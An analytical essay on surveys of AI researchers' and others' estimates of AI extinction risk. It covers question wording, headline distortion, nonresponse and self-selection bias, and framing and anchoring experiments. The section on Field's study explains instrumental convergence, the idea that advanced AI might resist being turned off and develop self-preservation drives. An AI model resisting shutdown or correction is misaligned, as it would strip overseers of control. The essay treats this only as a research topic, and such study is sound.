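The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a broader event that includes it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Loss of control is a familiar story about AI, and reading about it may bring a disaster to mind more easily than reading "future AI advances" does. A more charitable explanation is that some people took "human inability to control" as an assumption and estimated the chance of extinction if humans cannot control AI. That conditional probability could reasonably be higher. Asking the same people both questions and having them explain their answers would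 help distinguish the two explanations.

The mean probability of an "extremely bad" effect from high-level machine intelligence was 9.0%, well below the 16.2% for the basic extinction wording, and this time nearly all the participants answered both questions. The gap is similarly puzzling, because someone who thinks that only such powerful AI could cause a catastrophe should give a higher probability when told to assume that it will exist. The answer format may be part of the reason, since participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes and a higher figure for disaster left less for the other four. A few people may also expect a catastrophe from less capable AI, which only the extinction questions would cover.

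The 100-year wording gave more coherent results. Its mean of 14.4% was slightly lower than the mean for the same event with no deadline, as it should be. The small difference suggests that participants expected most of the danger to come within a century.

### How the results became headlines

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as versions of one claim, that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. That claim presents the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared belief. It also leaves out the outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its power. It would have been fairer to report that half of the published AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at 5% or more.

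Another popular claim, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction, could have come from either of two results in the 2022 round. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, 48% of 559 people gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" effect. The median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more, but only 162 people answered. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for a share near one half.

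Dropouts could also have skewed the 2022 answers, though probably not by much. Only 73% of the people who started that survey finished it, and the extinction questions came near the end. If people who found the subject silly were more likely to quit, those who remained would have been more worried than those who quit. But in 2023, 95% finished, and the results for the extinction questions were almost the same.

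The best support for the claim is the loss-of-control wording in 2023, for which 51% of 661 people gave 10% or more. Because they were assigned this wording at random, they are a fair sample of everyone who took part, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But "half" relies on the highest of that year's four results. The others were 47%, 41% and 38%. The highest result also came from the wording that seems to have led people to give incoherent answers. "Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question" would be accurate if it described those who replied rather than all AI researchers.

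In one passage, the 2024 paper mistakenly describes these as the shares who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. Its abstract and chart use "at least 10%", which must be right: if 51% of people had given more than 10% on the loss-of-control question, the median would have been above 10%, and it was exactly 10%. The difference between the two wordings could be large because so many people chose round numbers.

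Academic papers have quoted the results with varying care. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% figure and keeps both the condition, that AI can outperform humans at all tasks, and the phrase "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives only the mean for the 100-year wording, 14.4%, and calls it extinction risk. A reader who saw that paper and then a newspaper's 5% might think the experts had disagreed or changed their minds, although both numbers come from the same survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used the basic wording with an audience at Harvard, reports the median, the mean and the number of respondents, so readers can see how skewed the answers were.

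### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers on the 2023 mailing list. He read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher expects. He said people could use almost any result from such questions to support alarming conclusions.

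His complaint about the assumption applies to the 38% figure but not to the three extinction questions, because participants who think such machines will never exist can answer "0" to those. Conditional questions are also legitimate, since people can say what would follow from something they do not expect. But anyone who repeats the answer can easily leave out the condition. The question about high-level machine intelligence was also the only one that participants could not skip, so those who rejected its premise had to answer anyway or abandon the survey.

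Dietterich also complains more broadly that the survey asks how much people should worry, when researchers ought to be analysing each risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who later regretted taking part, complained that the questions invite speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. His criticism is reasonable, but adding a mechanism would not necessarily have produced lower or more careful answers. The loss-of-control wording outlines one, and it drew the highest estimates.

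Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that this did not rule out research on other questions. Her team also asked about more ordinary dangers. It gave about half of the participants a list of eleven scenarios before any mention of extinction, and 86% of this group said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

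Some critics also point to the funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has received support from other organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk from AI. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder. It also spent much of the money on paying participants, to attract people with no interest in the subject. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so readers can check the work themselves.

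### The people who did not reply

About 85% of the people who received an invitation in 2023 did not take part. If they were less worried than those who did, the published figures are too high. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias in several ways and did not find a large one.

AI Impacts first considered people who started the survey but skipped questions or left early. There were few of them, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. It also calculated a worst case in which the least worried 5% of participants left before the end and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be 45% of the way up the recorded answers, ranked from lowest to highest, instead of halfway. The answer at that point is still 5%.

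The team also used public information about people's careers to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. These sizeable differences would bias the results only if the groups also held different opinions, and their opinions were mostly similar. People in industry and people in universities had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions. People who took their first degree in Asia had a higher median, 10%, and were somewhat less likely to reply, which would have made the published figures too low.

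Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she does not usually answer strangers' requests for more work. She suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the results. The citation figures support her suspicion, though the absence of such people seems to have made little difference. In the whole sample, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" effect, compared with 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations. Time in the field made slightly more difference, with a share of 48% among people who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. That puts the group's median just below 5%.

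People who already worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply. Only 10.3% of participants said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts found that participants who had given the subject little or no thought had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as for all participants. This is the strongest evidence that the headline figure was not produced by people who were already worried.

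But it does not rule out a bias in the opposite direction. Dietterich did not take part because he had thought about the subject and rejected the survey's approach to it, and a comparison among people who replied cannot show how many others did the same. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who did not want to take part to say why. Twelve answered, and two of them listed wanting to prevent the consequences of such research among their reasons. Twelve answers are far too few to show how common that attitude is.

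The 5% median could have been different if the other 85% of the researchers contacted had replied. Of the 15% who did, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" effect. The share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower number, to about 94%, if they would all have given 5% or more. The median for the whole group falls below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the nonrespondents would have given at least 5%. That is only 9 points below the share among those who replied, and a difference of that size would not be surprising. It would probably lower the median to 3% or 4%, and bringing it close to zero would take a much larger difference.

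### What quick answers can establish

In the survey, about 1,560 published researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" effect from AI. Even if the sample was imperfect, this shows that some people who work in AI are worried about it. But in 2023, 68% of participants thought good effects more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad effects more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

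It is much harder to tell whether the estimates are accurate. The participants are experts in building AI, which is different from predicting its effects, and the survey did not ask them to defend their numbers. Sixteen minutes for the whole survey leaves little time to think about any one question. Dietterich doubts that most participants did a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues agree that the forecasts are unreliable, but point out that the average of many rough guesses is sometimes quite accurate. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but surveying more researchers will not correct a mistake that they may share from having read the same arguments.

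The probabilities also don't show what researchers want anyone to do. In 2023, participants said which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one, even though nearly half of those who answered the basic wording had put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions, and support for a slowdown can grow without anyone's probability changing. A researcher who has put the risk at 5% all along might start supporting a pause because other people now seem willing to agree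 to one.

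## How the answer changes with who is asked

The 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys came from people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Other groups have given higher figures, from a median of 10% among one set of AI safety researchers to about 50% in the audience at a public talk. A team at University College London (UCL) found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. These results come from different people answering different questions, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

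### An open question about worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on what the team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and offered no payment. Their published response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

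One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people.

Its position depends partly on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were all separate categories. Combining all five would give a total between 4% and 12%, depending on how many answers were in more than one category. But combining categories also increases the totals for other worries. The four categories about how people use AI, for example, together cover nearly 25% of answers.

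Karanam, who did most of the sorting, titled an article about the results *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered "Our survey suggests not". The data can't support that answer, because someone who names one worry may have others. Most homeowners insure against fire, though few would name it as their main worry about their house.

The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and are sure it will spread misinformation. If 97 name misinformation as their main worry and 3 name extinction, the UCL team would report 3% and AI Impacts would report a median of 5%. The UCL figure would still be 3% if those 97 people put the chance of extinction at zero, or at 30%. Similarly, in AI Impacts' own sample, far more people expressed serious concern about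 false information than gave extinction a high probability.

A median probability is easy to confuse with a share of experts. Experts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely catastrophic outcome, but *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the result as 5% of experts predicting one.

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer open questions because they think asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides their uncertainty. Open questions also let people raise subjects the organisers might have left off a list, such as hype, which 5.1% named. The answers show that most AI researchers, even those who expect very capable AI, think first of something other than extinction. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment,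 compared with 1% of those who disagreed. These answers don't measure how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is.

### Two views of what AI is

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, so the results are not probabilities, despite the title.

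The answers formed two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the other, people saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

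These clusters are patterns of correlation, and many individuals don't fit neatly into either. In the full results, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the study's abstract says 78%), and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. The shares total 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and thinks newspapers present it as 20%, can reasonably believe both that people exaggerate it and that researchers should work on it. The 77% therefore shows broad support for taking the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence of how large people think the risk is.

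Field also asked how well participants knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI designing bridges and an AI playing chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone turned it off. If advanced AI systems reason this way, they might resist being turned off even though nobody gave them that goal.

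At least 37% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence, and probably more, although the abstract states that only 21% "had heard of" it. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of participants agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, more than twice the share who knew the term for the argument well. Some may have worked out the idea themselves or learned it from films.

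### Whether learning the arguments makes people worry

Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also have arisen because people who were already worried went looking for the literature.

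Safety researchers may have produced part of the correlation. They need to know the terms for their work, and many chose it because they were worried. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But there were probably only about eight safety researchers, since Field's percentages for participants' jobs fit a total of 86 people better than 111.

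A randomised experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field included a small one. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

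Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which makes this a weak test of how years of familiarity might affect concern.

The change was clearer in a before-and-after survey at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares also ran the survey, which they describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

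About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both times. The survey used AI Impacts' basic extinction question, but respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of typing a number. The organisers also told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional probabilities.

The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range afterwards. If each answer is treated as the midpoint of its range, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole range because enough answers rose above 60% to put the middle one there. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down, which is too lopsided to be chance.

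| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' estimates changed most, as one would expect if the arguments persuaded people who had not heard them before. The downward shift among self-described experts came from just two people. Before the talk, people's estimates were not significantly related to how familiar they were with the arguments.

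The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. An hour with one speaker seems a weak basis for more confidence in such a forecast, though newcomers who have just heard the main arguments may reasonably feel less confused.

The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Anonymous polling makes a wish to agree less likely as an explanation but doesn't rule it out. The organisers also asked their questions right after the event, and the effect of a persuasive talk can fade. The survey is best read as evidence that hearing the case for danger can raise newcomers' estimates, at least briefly. It is much less clear that the same would happen to the machine learning researchers in Field's sample,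 many of whom already had firm views about what AI is.

### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

Unsurprisingly, people who work on AI safety give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. How much their answers vary between surveys is less obvious.

In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues (2021) surveyed safety and governance researchers for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They invited 135 people, and 75 (56%) replied. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%.

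Nine months later, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, many of them at organisations that Clarke and colleagues had also contacted. The 44 who replied estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was 20% for a loss caused by too little technical safety research, and 30% for one caused by AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended.

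The second question covers fewer causes than the one in 2020, which also included deliberate misuse, but its median was three times as high. MIRI's staff account for only a little of the gap. Their median was 70%, and they made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. Among people who named other employers, the median was still 26%. Some people may have thought that more outcomes would count as "drastically less" valuable than as an "existential catastrophe", since a pleasant future could still fall far short of the best one possible. The 2020 survey also offered a list of percentages with 14 options below 10% and only 2 above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

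The MIRI researcher had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability of more than 10% when asked something close to the survey's first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from that group (58%) did so, a smaller share than the researcher had predicted.

The most recent of these surveys comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers asked attendees in February for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median answer from AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

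The question did not mention AI, though news reports could easily call the result safety leaders' estimate of AI risk. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still had a major influence, even with humans as they exist today gone.

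| People asked | Answers | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, 2021 | 44 | Much less valuable future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
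| Audience at Harvard before the talk, 2026 | 89 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, if companies are largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The events and conditions in the questions differ between groups, so the last column cannot be used to rank how worried the groups are.

### How self-selection moves a median

Several groups were asked, in the same words, whether they agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of students agreed. 70% of US voters agreed in a 2023 poll. Among the people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in 2026, 93% agreed before his talk.

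Opinion may have changed in the two or three years between these surveys, and few people in the audience were undergraduates. But people who attend an evening talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are usually already interested in the subject. Who chooses to attend a talk or answer a survey can change the result, even if everyone answers honestly.

Self-selection can distort a survey's results more when the response rate is low. Suppose that 1,000 researchers receive a survey about AI risk. If they all answered, 700 would say 2% and 300 would say 20%, so the median would be 2%. But the more worried researchers find the subject more interesting, and 15% of them reply, compared with 5% of the others. The survey therefore receives 45 answers of 20% and 35 answers of 2%. Its response rate is 8%, close to the UCL team's, and its median is 20%, ten times the median for all 1,000 researchers.

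If more than 600 people had replied, the median could not have been wrong in this way. At most 300 of them could be worried, so most answers would be 2% regardless of who replied. Inviting more people would not prevent the error. If each group replied at the same rate as before, a survey sent to 100,000 people would get 8,000 answers and the same wrong median, with a narrower margin of error.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction if the people who think most about extinction are tired of surveys and reply less often. Field tried to reduce this bias by reporting results for academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately. This helps when one profession replies more often than another, but it can't correct for worried academics replying more often than other academics.

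The same problem affects majorities just as much, including the one for slowing or stopping advanced AI that Sandle reported in November 2026. How well that majority represents researchers in general depends on how many people the organisers invited and who replied. If supporters of a slowdown were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they could make up 55% of the replies but only 38% of the people invited.

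Surveys of safety professionals also have a selection problem, which would remain even if everyone replied. The results would accurately describe what safety researchers think, but most of them joined the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Selection also affects surveys of people who build AI. Someone who became convinced that the work would probably kill everyone might well leave, which would lower the average estimate among those who stayed. Critics of the 2026 summit added that its organisers had chosen guests from one school of thought within AI safety. The organisers partly agreed but replied that attendees held a wide range of views.

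### Who is an expert on this question

Considering what each group knows is better than excluding everyone with a stake or a prior opinion, which would leave almost nobody who knows anything about AI.

Machine learning researchers know how current systems work and what may soon be possible, but Field found that most knew little about research on controlling much more capable systems. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares them to software developers, who are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. Safety researchers have spent more time on the arguments about catastrophe, but those in Field's small sample were slightly less familiar with some technical ideas in ordinary machine learning.

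People who study the arguments about AI risk have long given higher probabilities of catastrophe than people who build the systems. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 550 people with some claim to AI expertise between 2012 and 2014. Respondents in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

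If expertise means knowing the safety literature, experts will give the higher number, partly because concern about AI is one reason people study that literature. Similarly, a poll of theologians would be a poor way to settle whether God exists, even though they know the arguments better than most people, because belief is one reason people take up theology. Pandemic specialists also tend to worry about pandemics, and that isn't a good reason to ignore them. But outsiders can check their judgement against past outbreaks, while AI safety researchers can't yet offer a similar check for extinction.

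O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL make a different argument for listening to the people closest to the technology. Sociologists have found that people who work directly on a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed, who see the finished results but not the difficulties. O'Donovan and colleagues say their findings fit this pattern. But their survey mainly shows that researchers have many different worries, and each researcher could still be certain about their own.

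The probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on how governments and armed forces respond, a subject that neither machine learning nor safety researchers study professionally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers 111 national security professionals, nearly all of whom had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. In its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the institute reports that 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

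That question connects an estimate to a decision, which most P(doom) surveys don't do, but the answers don't show what the estimate was. The 61% includes both a person who puts the risk at 2% and would accept no more than 1% and a person who puts it at 60% and would accept 50%. It excludes someone who puts the risk at 30% and would accept 40%, even though that person thinks catastrophe is far more likely than the first person does.

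No single profession has expertise in every part of the question. Machine learning researchers are the best people to ask how soon AI could have dangerous abilities, while safety researchers have thought most about whether such systems would pursue goals their makers did not intend. National security staff know more about whether anyone would stop those systems. A person's overall probability draws on all of these judgements, most of which are outside that person's expertise.

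## Experiments on question wording and answer format

The same people can give very different answers when a question's format changes. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, their median answer was 5%. When it asked the same group again in another format, the median was 1 in 15 million.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to compare ordinary people with the experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions) in its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The graduates' median probabilities fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's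 research director, he recalled wondering whether the tournament had been worth the trouble, since random people on the internet gave similar numbers.

The researchers then went back to the same group with a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Participants now filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of typing a percentage.

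| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. People seem to have had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how large any of them are.

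The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Participants were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected the format, since people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test with two groups. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible.

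Both changes could matter if people choose a position on a scale instead of a number. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely might pick a point one-twentieth of the way up, which is 5% on a scale from 0% to 100%. The examples suggest a scale from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 2, on which each step multiplies the chance by the same factor. The same position on that scale is about 1 in 4.6 million. The two answers would differ by a factor of more than 200,000, even though the person felt the same about extinction.

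A follow-up supports this explanation. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be bad at judging small probabilities or might be trying to say that the risk is very low. In either case, their answers depend more on the list than on how likely they think extinction is.

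The lower median is not necessarily the more accurate one. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in a 78-year period, such as 2022 to 2100, is roughly 1 in 13,000. An estimate of 1 in 15 million implies that humanity is more than a thousand times safer than that, despite nuclear weapons. The median also reveals little about the most worried participants. If one person in ten still answered 1 in 10, the mean would be at least 1%, whatever the others answered.

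Examples can make people more accurate, at least when the true figure is known. When Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez during the interview for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning deaths, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one person's guess, but the same method can work on a larger scale. A team led by the institute's collaborator Pavel Atanasov has been comparing ways of asking about rare events with known frequencies. By September 2024, with a few hundred participants, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not hold up.

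A method that improves estimates of the risk of death by lightning may not improve estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Rodriguez could compare two causes of death that both happen every year, but nobody has a count of extinctions caused by AI. Karger hopes to address part of this problem with intermediate questions, such as how likely lightning will be to kill someone 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the risk.

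### The estimates that tournament forecasters saw

People in the tournament itself also saw numbers before giving their own, but these were much higher. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. One critic pointed out that four of the seven are 5% and doubted that the experts' final median, a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, was close to that figure by coincidence.

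The critic was describing anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the 10 and 45% among those who had seen the 65, even though the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question.

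The tournament's results fit this explanation only partly. According to Karger, the AI experts' median was 6% in their first, private answers and 3% by the end. The list could have influenced the 6% if they had already read it, but months of discussion then moved them away from its most common figure. Superforecasters had access to the same material and went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The list can explain the gap between the groups only if experts are much easier to anchor than superforecasters, which nobody has shown. The AI Impacts surveys also produced a median of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of human power, without showing participants any earlier estimates.

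A participant who put the risk at 22% suspected that social pressure had held down the highest answers. The material also mentioned estimates by the philosophers Toby Ord (10%) and Joe Carlsmith, and this participant thought many others had treated those as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to sound even crazier. If so, removing the estimates might have raised the average.

Following a published estimate can be reasonable rather than a bias. Karger remembers experts who openly based their forecasts on Ord's, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. An expert who trusts Ord's judgement has a reason to move towards 10%, but seeing a wheel stop at 65 gives people no reason to change their answers. The organisers could have separated deference from anchoring by randomly giving some participants a different list of estimates, or none.

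Even without such a test, the list weakens one argument for the tournament's numbers. Karger worried that the most alarmed experts might have been too busy to take part, but was reassured because the answers resembled those in earlier studies. If participants had those studies in front of them, the resemblance is much weaker evidence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters did much to change the other side's views, so people's numbers were mostly set before the debates began.

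### Years or probabilities, tasks or jobs

The AI Impacts surveys provide better evidence about experts, because their participants were AI researchers and the organisers assigned the wordings at random. But the main comparisons are about when AI will reach certain abilities, not whether it will cause a catastrophe.

In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two ways. In *fixed-probability* questions, respondents are given a probability, such as 50%, and name the year by which an event will be that likely. In *fixed-year* questions, they are given a number of years and say how likely the event is by then. Both answers are points on the same curve, which shows the event's probability rising from near zero as the years pass. Someone who puts the 50% point 40 years away should therefore answer "50%" when asked how likely the event is within 40 years.

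Researchers' answers about when machines would outdo humans at every task depended on how AI Impacts asked the question. Participants asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years away. Others, asked for the probability within 40 years, gave a median of 30%. If the yearly chance were constant, 30% after 40 years would mean 50% after about 78 years, nearly four decades later than the first group's median. The gap is smaller if the yearly chance rises as AI improves, as most people would expect.

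Grace and colleagues saw such effects in every question that asked for a prediction, and in their pilot studies. They combined the two sets of answers with equal weight. This is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which format is better, but if one is biased, half of its bias remains in the result. Later surveys use both formats, including *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and the public when AI might have subjective experience.

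*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,147 people that allows answer formats to be compared both between different people and within the same person. Each participant answered two sets of questions twice, several surveys apart, giving probabilities once and quantities once. Comparing different people can show that a format changes a group's answers, but identifying which individuals contradict themselves requires both answers from the same person.

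The choice between tasks and occupations made an even larger difference. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
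| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

The questions also came with different introductions. Before researchers gave a date for automating all occupations, AI Impacts asked them about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had them name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job probably makes full automation seem further away, while "every task" may remind them of things computers already do well. As in the experiment with the public, it is hard to separate the effect of the question from that of what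 people saw before it.

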